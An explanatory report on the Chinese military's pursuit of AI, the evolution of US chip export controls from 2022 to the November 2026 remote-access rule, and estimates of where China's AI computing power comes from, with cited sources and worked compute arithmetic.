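# China's military AI under export controls: computing scale, state direction, infrastructure and the gap with NATO

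## What does China's military want from AI, and what would closing the gap with NATO mean?

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answers to the Chinese Communist Party. It consists of an army, a navy, an air force and a rocket force, with smaller arms for space, cyber operations, information networks and logistics. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The PLA wants to build artificial intelligence into its weapons, command posts, targeting and supply system. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, partly to slow that effort. China has kept advancing, and analysts disagree about how much of the gap it has closed with NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe.

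### From mechanised to intelligentised

The PLA calls war in which AI runs through all these functions intelligentised warfare. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 Chinese military articles and news pieces for the research organisation RAND, describes it as the third stage in a sequence. The first stage, mechanisation, meant acquiring modern weapons to match those of other major militaries in number and quality. The second, informatisation, meant drawing digital data from those weapons and connecting them. Large numbers of connected weapons produce more data than staff officers can read, so intelligentisation adds software that manages the data, automates some weapons and speeds up decisions.

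A mechanised coastal missile battery has good missiles. An informatised one also receives the radar picture from a ship 300 kilometres away. In an intelligentised force, software would combine that picture with satellite images and intercepted radio signals, identify the aircraft carrier among the merchant ships and propose which battery should fire.

Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* includes a translated newspaper article by Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. Xu placed the drive for mechanisation in the 1950s, informatisation from the 1990s and intelligentisation in Xi's "new era". Official guidelines now treat mechanisation as "basically accomplished", but the other two stages run side by side, and much of what the PLA buys as AI consists of sensors, databases and links between them, which belong to informatisation.

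The fullest official account of how the PLA expects to fight is the US Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). The PLA's core operational concept, multi-domain precision warfare, joins sensors and command systems on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The PLA plans to use this network to find weak points in the way American forces operate, then strike them with whichever force is best placed. AI is meant to process the information fast enough for the PLA to act on it. Chinese authors write constantly about shortening the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it and checking the damage.

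Much of this is still theory. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* found in 2021 that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentisation, let alone a formal plan, although its theorists already hoped for "leapfrog development" past their adversaries. The Department of War judged that the PLA was still working out the doctrine three years later. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* describes rules that direct theorists to work out how to win an intelligentised war.

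China's target dates are more definite than its doctrine. The government's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan set the civilian targets, calling for major breakthroughs by 2025 and for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The PLA has separate targets, which the Department of War quotes from Chinese statements. It is to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization" by 2027, basically complete its modernisation by 2035, and be a "world-class" force by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

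The Pentagon interprets the 2027 goal as requiring the PLA to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year, while deterring the United States with nuclear and other strategic weapons and keeping neighbouring countries out of the war. But it says Beijing has kept significant requirements of the goal secret. The published wording includes no quantities, such as a number of AI systems or a level of performance, so outsiders cannot tell whether the PLA's AI work is on schedule.

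### Chips, compute and clusters

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, is a processor that does many of these multiplications at once. High-bandwidth memory, a fast type of stacked memory placed beside the processor, keeps it supplied with numbers. Compute is the computing power that these chips provide. Every country has a mix of strong and weak chips, so analysts often convert its stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing power. A cluster is a set of AI chips, from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands, connected by links fast enough for them to work as one computer.

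In training, the cluster works through an enormous body of text or images and adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts that material well. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or label ships in a satellite picture.

Training a model takes far more computing than inference. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so one chip would need about 475 years, and 10,000 chips about 17 days. Writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes only about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second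 of computation on one chip. Memory makes this slower in real use, and a model of that size has to be split across a few chips, but a single rack is enough to run it.

Washington targeted chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to restrict. Researchers publish their methods, and China has plenty of engineers and data. Advanced chips are physical goods, and in 2022 their production depended on a handful of companies in the United States and friendly countries. Nvidia designed most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan made them. Only the Dutch firm ASML sold the machines that print the finest circuits, and three South Korean and American firms made nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

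The Department of War calls advanced chips the "implied foundation" of the PLA's ambition, and judges that limited access to the best AI chips still constrained China's AI sector in 2024. Given the arithmetic above, that constraint may not apply as strongly to the military. A shortage most affects those who train the largest models, and the PLA may be able to make good use of models that a civilian company has already trained.

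### The claim, and five ways to measure a gap

The claim examined here is that three things are together narrowing the gap between China and NATO in military AI. First, China gathers computing power on a large scale from several sources, even without free access to the best chips. Second, the state directs civilian AI work towards the military. Third, heavy spending on infrastructure supplies the data centres and the electricity.

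News reports usually make a smaller claim. The headline of ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) refers to China closing "the technology gap with the US". Extending that claim to the military gap with NATO requires two more inferences, from technology to armed forces and from one country to an alliance. Either could fail even if all three mechanisms work as described. It helps to split "the gap" into five measures that can change independently.

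| Measure | What it compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The number and power of AI chips on each side | Civilian firms hold most of the chips, and a national total leaves out who can use them for what |
| Model quality | How well each side's best models do on tests | A military may lack access to the best model, or may not need it |
| Fielded systems | AI-enabled weapons, sensors and command tools that units actually have | Parades and trade fairs mix working equipment with prototypes |
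| Skill in use | Whether officers and crews can get results from these systems under pressure | It has no unit, and exercises are a poor substitute for war |
| Spending | Money for defence, equipment and computing | Budgets omit items, and a dollar buys different amounts in different countries |

According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, chip shortages and Beijing's policy priorities have both pushed Chinese AI developers to compete on more than model capability. A ranking of the most capable models therefore captures only part of what they are trying to do.

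Skill is on the list because Chinese authorities themselves emphasise it. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* shows that official commentary around China's 15th Five-Year Plan warns against treating technology as the main marker of military modernisation and calls for people who are both technically competent and politically reliable. The PLA has not fought a war in decades, and foreign specialists disagree about how well it would do in one. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, describes a debate in which some hold that the PLA's culture and organisation, or its overriding duty to protect Party rule, would keep it from fighting a modern war effectively.

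Beijing announced a defence budget of about $231 billion for 2024. The Department of War puts the real figure at roughly $304 billion to $377 billion, and still ranks China second to the United States. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* covers a Washington consultancy's conclusion, in December 2026, that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment. Both findings can be true, because defence budgets also cover pay, operations and upkeep.

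### Why NATO is an awkward yardstick

NATO owns very few weapons itself and relies on the forces of its 32 member states. Most of the alliance's AI strength, in chips, models and the companies that make them, is American, so comparing China with NATO as a whole mostly means comparing it with the United States. Excluding the United States may well give a different answer, since China could be level with or ahead of the European allies on some measure and well behind the Americans on the same one.

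The PLA measures itself against the United States. Its writings call that country the "strong enemy", and according to the Department of War it trains professional opposing units to copy American equipment, organisation and tactics. Wang and colleagues describe its most ambitious long-term goal as matching or exceeding the US military by mid-century. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worry that American AI could help to locate and strike China's nuclear missiles.

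A total for NATO also assumes that all its members would fight in the same war, and that assumption is weakest in the Pacific. NATO's mutual-defence clause covers attacks in Europe, North America and the North Atlantic area, so a war over Taiwan with American involvement would not automatically bring in the alliance. The Pentagon considers such a war the most demanding case in the PLA's planning. The European allies cannot be sure of American support in a European war either. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, sees "a quiet retreat from European defense" behind the Pentagon's account of its own progress.

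### What outsiders can see

Public procurement notices give the most detail about what the PLA wants, though they don't show what was delivered. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of those reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. The paper found no requests for major weapons systems, and its data include no classified purchases. The documents have since gone offline and the paper doesn't cite individual ones, so other researchers cannot easily check its interpretation.

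Award notices are somewhat stronger evidence of real equipment than tenders. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that also published the tender study, collected 2,857 award notices from the same two years and found 1,560 winning organisations, of which only 338 had won more than once. An award shows that the PLA chose a supplier, but not whether the product worked or reached a unit.

Comparisons over time are also unreliable. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of procurement records from 2020. The difference between that figure and the 9,000 tenders is not a good measure of growth, because tenders are requests rather than contracts and the samples differ.

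Patents and journal articles show what Chinese engineers are thinking about, often years before any equipment exists, and sometimes none ever does. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of PLA units using AI in logistics, and many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. They found only concepts for faster kill chains and for machines that cooperate in combat, with no concrete application or published result. That may not mean there are none, because a military has good reason to keep such results secret. They could read only an abstract or summary of some articles, and they note that Chinese news media may leave out weaknesses that embarrass the Party. Experts quoted in Euronews' *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026) said the extent of China's military AI remained unclear despite its public displays of autonomous drones and "robot dogs".

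Official American reports have the great advantage of drawing on secret intelligence, but readers cannot inspect it. The Pentagon's 2025 report mostly describes 2024, and it qualifies many of its judgements with "probably" or "likely", words that others tend to drop when quoting them. Its counts can also be hard to reconcile. In one place the Pentagon counts more than 359 Chinese intelligence and surveillance satellites as of January 2024. In another it adds 67 launches during that year and gives a total of more than 500. The two totals may use different definitions, but the report does not explain the difference.

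Analysts assess compute mainly through satellite images and estimates of chip stocks. Images can show a data centre's size, cooling equipment and power lines, but not which chips are inside, how many are running or who is using them. Stock estimates start from sales, factory output and known smuggling cases, then multiply these figures through a series of assumptions, so an early error carries through to the total. Comparing the two militaries directly is harder still. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* says that even establishing where either one stands is difficult.

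Many of those who publish on the subject also have a stake in the answer. The Pentagon cites Chinese capabilities when it asks Congress for money. US intelligence agencies write ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) to set out the most serious threats to the country, a task that doesn't call for dwelling on an adversary's failures. The current administration also wants better relations with Beijing and says so in the preface to the Pentagon's report. Nvidia loses Chinese sales because of the export controls and has argued that they mainly help its Chinese rivals. Probasco and colleagues, by contrast, warn that relaxing the controls would help the PLA. Beijing benefits when Taiwan believes that the PLA is formidable and when American officials believe that export controls are useless, so it has little reason to publish its setbacks.

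## What do the export controls restrict, and how have they changed since 2022?

The United States controls sales of AI hardware to China mainly by requiring the seller to get a licence, and it forbids few sales outright. Most of the changes since 2022 have altered which goods need a licence or how willing officials are to grant one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. They cover finished AI chips, the memory used with them, the machines that make chips, and the factories abroad that make chips for Chinese designers. Since 19 November 2026 they have also covered chips in data centres outside China, if the data centre rents enough of them to Chinese companies.

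### How a chip comes to need a licence

An American company can usually ship an AI chip to China without a licence if the chip's performance is below a set threshold. Above the threshold, the company must apply to BIS, which consults the Pentagon and other departments before deciding. The decision depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to agree, while under case-by-case review they have no default answer. BIS can move a chip from one policy to the other without changing the threshold, as it did with Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

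The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by length puts these speeds on one scale. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area. The H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

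Under the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023, a data-centre chip falls into the top band if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The density test is meant to stop manufacturers from selling small, efficient chips that each stay under 4,800 but that customers could combine. A lower band, with a lighter procedure, covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

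Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market around these limits. The chip performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just below both thresholds for the lower band. Neither measure counts memory speed, and the H20 has plenty of fast memory. Memory often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was much better at inference than one would expect from its TPP.

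### Memory, machines and factories

BIS has controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. The makers are mostly South Korean, and the United States applies the controls to them through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. The same rule applies to TSMC in Taiwan.

Controls on chipmaking machines serve a longer-term purpose, which is to keep China from making advanced chips that could replace Nvidia's. The October 2022 rule restricted American machines and technicians. But the Dutch firm ASML and several Japanese firms also make equipment that an advanced factory needs, so Washington needed their governments to act too. The Netherlands had never allowed ASML to sell China its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for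 some older models. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export control list that year.

The three sets of rules still don't match. A CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) examined how toolmakers in other countries had used America's unilateral restrictions to win Chinese customers, and advised Washington to limit further unilateral controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes American controls as historically stricter than those of Europe and Asia. When BIS extended its controls on foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted countries with comparable controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* calls these exemptions a reward for alignment.

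A Chinese company could also design an AI chip itself and pay a foreign factory to make it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued due-diligence rules for such factories. They must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is on an approved list or other evidence, such as a low transistor count confirmed by a trusted packaging company, shows that it isn't. In June 2025 Taiwan, where TSMC is based, put Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, on its own list of companies that Taiwanese firms cannot supply without a licence.

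### From a few chips to the whole world, 2022–2025

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links, and sold them to China legally. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied too heavily on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale, and underestimated how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. BIS itself concluded that the permitted chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted in another CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025).

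A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the test for controlled chips in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, the main change was that BIS dropped link speed as a criterion, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. The package also covered more machines and added companies to the Entity List, BIS's register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Rhodium Group's *All In* described Washington as "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service", meaning the rental of computing power, but that regulation took three more years.

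The December 2024 package mainly targeted China's ability to make chips. Besides the memory control, it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

In the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended licence requirements for advanced chips to almost every country and added a control on the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. Eighteen favoured partners, listed by Export Compliance Daily, were exempt from its caps on chip quantities. Only 12 of them were in NATO, so 19 other members of the alliance, including Poland, would have faced caps on American chips. Small buyers anywhere outside the embargoed countries could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700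 H100s, without a licence.

Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the diffusion rule. In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations until November 2026, and for those 18 months companies were unsure which parts still reflected official policy.

### The H20 and the H200

The US reversed its policy on chip sales to China itself more than once in 2025. In April the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds, which TPP does not measure. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from these sales. Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

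In December 2025 President Trump went further, saying he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. The government would take 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the arrangement routed the chips through the United States, where the government could collect the 25% as a tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

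A BIS rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit at roughly 36,000.

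The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders, and that shipments to China will not exceed half the units of that product sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. These last two conditions are the main safeguard against a commercial buyer passing computing power to the PLA, and they rely largely on the buyer's own procedures.

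BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. A Chinese firm was therefore more likely to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, although in Kuala Lumpur it could rent them from a local company without a licence.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the January change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The lower figure is based on H200-class chips being available, but they still legally require a licence, and their supply has proved fragile for another reason.

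On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. BIS had not withdrawn the January rule, so the decision appears to have been Nvidia's own, and the company could presumably reverse it. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

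### The November 2026 rule

Until that month, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was barred from importing. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a BIS opinion from January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014. The opinion held that export law does not apply to a company providing computing power over a network, because it sends no goods abroad. This left Chinese developers free to train models on restricted chips in Malaysia or anywhere else.

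The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this route. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a think-tank fellow who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

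The rule applies to the chips and still doesn't treat rental as an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

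"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The training run worked through earlier, which takes 10,000 H100s about 17 days, would take 760 H100s about seven and a half months. A Chinese developer could still train a respectable model below the threshold, but more slowly than its American competitors.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the provisions that make the threshold harder to evade. Data centres that share their workloads over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's workload across several buildings. If a data centre buys chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. American chips remain controlled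 when they are put inside a foreign-made server. This part of the rule does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one risk losing future supplies.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file regular reports, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for a licence. The exemption appears to lift only this country-based requirement, so an American operator that rented more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia to a Chinese company would still need a licence for its chips. BIS also warns that countries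 that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter export rules.

The rule gives chip factories fewer ways to rebut the presumption introduced in January 2025. Some evidence that a factory or packaging company could previously use to show that a chip was harmless is no longer enough, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. The rule targets Chinese design firms that order chips through companies in third countries.

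Companies reacted before any licence decisions were due. Nvidia told its server manufacturers to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times story relayed by ChinaTechNews in *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business may return once suppliers know how BIS intends to treat applications.

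### What remains open

The threshold does not affect most military use of AI, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than the several hundred H100s that a customer can rent abroad before the rule applies. A PLA unit or contractor would more likely be constrained by other restrictions, such as the Entity List, or by its own security rules, which would hardly allow it to process secret data in a foreign data centre. The November rule mainly limits the civilian companies that train the models.

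Chinese companies can also still rent chips inside the United States, because export controls do not cover chips that stay in the country. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has quietly let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware on American soil under both Biden and Trump. The US government can monitor and interrupt this use more easily than it could in Johor, but the companies get the same computing power.

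The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. But they run on the same chips as other AI, so enforcers have to check that a Chinese company is not using its recommender cluster abroad to train other AI. The American Action Forum doubts that enforcers can track AI chips at scale.

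Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. If BIS acts on these assertions, operators who relied on the old opinions could face penalties for past business. Case-by-case review also lets officials decide how strict the whole system is, and they have not yet published any record of decisions under it.

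Congress may settle some of this with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote use, whether or not any chip crosses a border. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It must still pass the Senate, where two Republicans and two Democrats have sponsored a version, and be signed by the president. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the bill is meant to clarify that some foreign use of computing power hosted in the United States falls under export law. That would address the rentals that Rogelberg describes.

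Three other bills are closer to passage. By 8 December the House had added the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to its annual defence bill, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes similar Senate proposals, which would let Congress review licences for AI chips to China, have the Commerce Department track where chips end up, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for tighter chip bills on 3 December, which Politico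 called a significant endorsement.

### Stated aims, and Beijing's objection

The American government has given military reasons for the controls from the start. A 2024 BIS rule, reproduced by FR Tracker, lists electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming among the uses of advanced AI, and quotes the US intelligence agencies on China's pursuit of "intelligent weapons platforms". The November 2026 rule adds the development of weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

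Beijing rejects this account. Its foreign ministry has said since 2022 that Washington stretches the idea of national security and abuses export controls to contain China and preserve the US technological lead. China challenged the October 2022 rule at the World Trade Organization that December. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its controls on memory chips and chipmaking machines, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. Both metals are used in some chips and military sensors.

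American documents lend the objection some support. According to CSIS, one purpose of the controls is to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". BIS writes in its January 2026 rule that the conditions on H200 sales are partly meant to keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That aim concerns the whole economy, and a purely military restriction would not need it. But the exemption for recommender systems would make little sense if Washington wanted to hold back every Chinese use of AI.

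The two governments may be describing the same policy. A bank and a missile designer can use the same AI chip, and BIS cannot reliably tell from abroad which Chinese companies will share their computing power with the PLA. It therefore restricts them all based on where they are headquartered, and the civilian economy bears most of the cost. Americans disagree about whether the controls are worth this cost. In Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, supporters of tighter controls argue that computing power could shape future military balances and that caution justifies the expense. Critics reply that broad restrictions hurt American firms and push China towards self-reliance, without any defined or measured security gains.

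### Where policy could go next

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms under two possible American policies. In the first, Trump makes a deal with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large US cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce the controls on rental and smuggling and roll back the H200 licences. For each policy, Rhodium varies how fast China expands its own chip production.

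| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain, with rental through US companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In the short run, the US lead in computing power depends mostly on American policy. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 lead from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030, growth in China's own chip production matters at least as much, because strict controls with fast Chinese growth leave the same fivefold lead as a lenient bargain with slow growth. If strict controls caused the faster growth, as Huang and others argue, Washington would have gained very little from enforcing them. These ratios compare national totals and don't show how much computing power either military could use.

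Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two is more likely than either, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House keep Trump from committing to one. Policy already looked muddled in early December. BIS had added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November, a week after releasing the strictest rule of Trump's second term. But the January rule allowing H200 sales was still in force, although Nvidia was declining to use it.

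## Where does China's AI computing power come from?

Chinese companies have bought some AI chips legally from American companies, obtained others through smugglers and bought more from Chinese makers such as Huawei, and they rent the rest in data centres abroad. No single source supplies most of the total. Only the legal purchases from American companies are well documented, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts.

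ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates the computing power from each source. It converts every chip to H100-equivalents using the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and mostly counts chips delivered by the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
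| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The low end of the range for the total is the sum of the four low figures, and the high end is the sum of the four high figures. China's real total would be near either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. A companion article in ChinaTalk estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after finishing, but the first is still confident of his total only to within an order of magnitude.

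Chinese-made chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power and half of the computing power located inside the country. Huawei accounts for nearly four-fifths of them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed.

### What China bought legally

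Each American export rule left some chips on sale, and Chinese companies bought them until the next rule stopped the trade. ChinaTalk's figures, based on data from the research group Epoch AI, show how much they bought in each period.

| Period | Main chips | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Nvidia A100 | 201,000 | 63,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia A800 and H800 | 237,500 | 155,000 |
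| October 2023 to April 2025 | Nvidia H20, AMD MI308X | 1.53 million | 245,000 |

About 86% of this computing power came from chips that Nvidia and AMD had adapted to stay under American export limits. Only the A100s and a few AMD chips were standard models. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told Congress that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year when the A800 and H800 were legal, though that figure also includes other products.

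H100-equivalents understate the H20's capacity for inference, which means running finished models. China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, and each counts as only 0.15 of an H100 because its peak speed is low. But memory speed often limits inference, and the H20 reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, against about 3,350 for the H100. By that measure, these H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, so China can run finished models on a considerably larger scale than the table suggests. Memory speed would be the more relevant measure for an armed force that mostly runs models trained by others.

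### Licensed chips: approved and delivered

Neither table includes the H200s that President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed in November that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

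An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as slightly more, so in six months BIS approved nearly twice as much computing power as China had legally bought from American companies in all previous years. Nvidia had wanted to sell far more. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) describes a single application, from 19 December 2025, to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers. Tencent and ByteDance, with their subsidiaries, could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. Alibaba, Kuaishou and DiDi could each buy 75,000 in total, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests a limit on how many chips one supplier could sell to one buyer.

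Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Law report that the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. A listing means that the Pentagon sees a link to the Chinese military or its industrial base, but it doesn't show that the company uses its AI chips for military work.

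Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. The committee's records, dated 11 May 2026, list the approved licences as "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but had been "very few". One reason for the delay was that Beijing also had to approve the imports. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, then reportedly stopped production while it waited for that approval.

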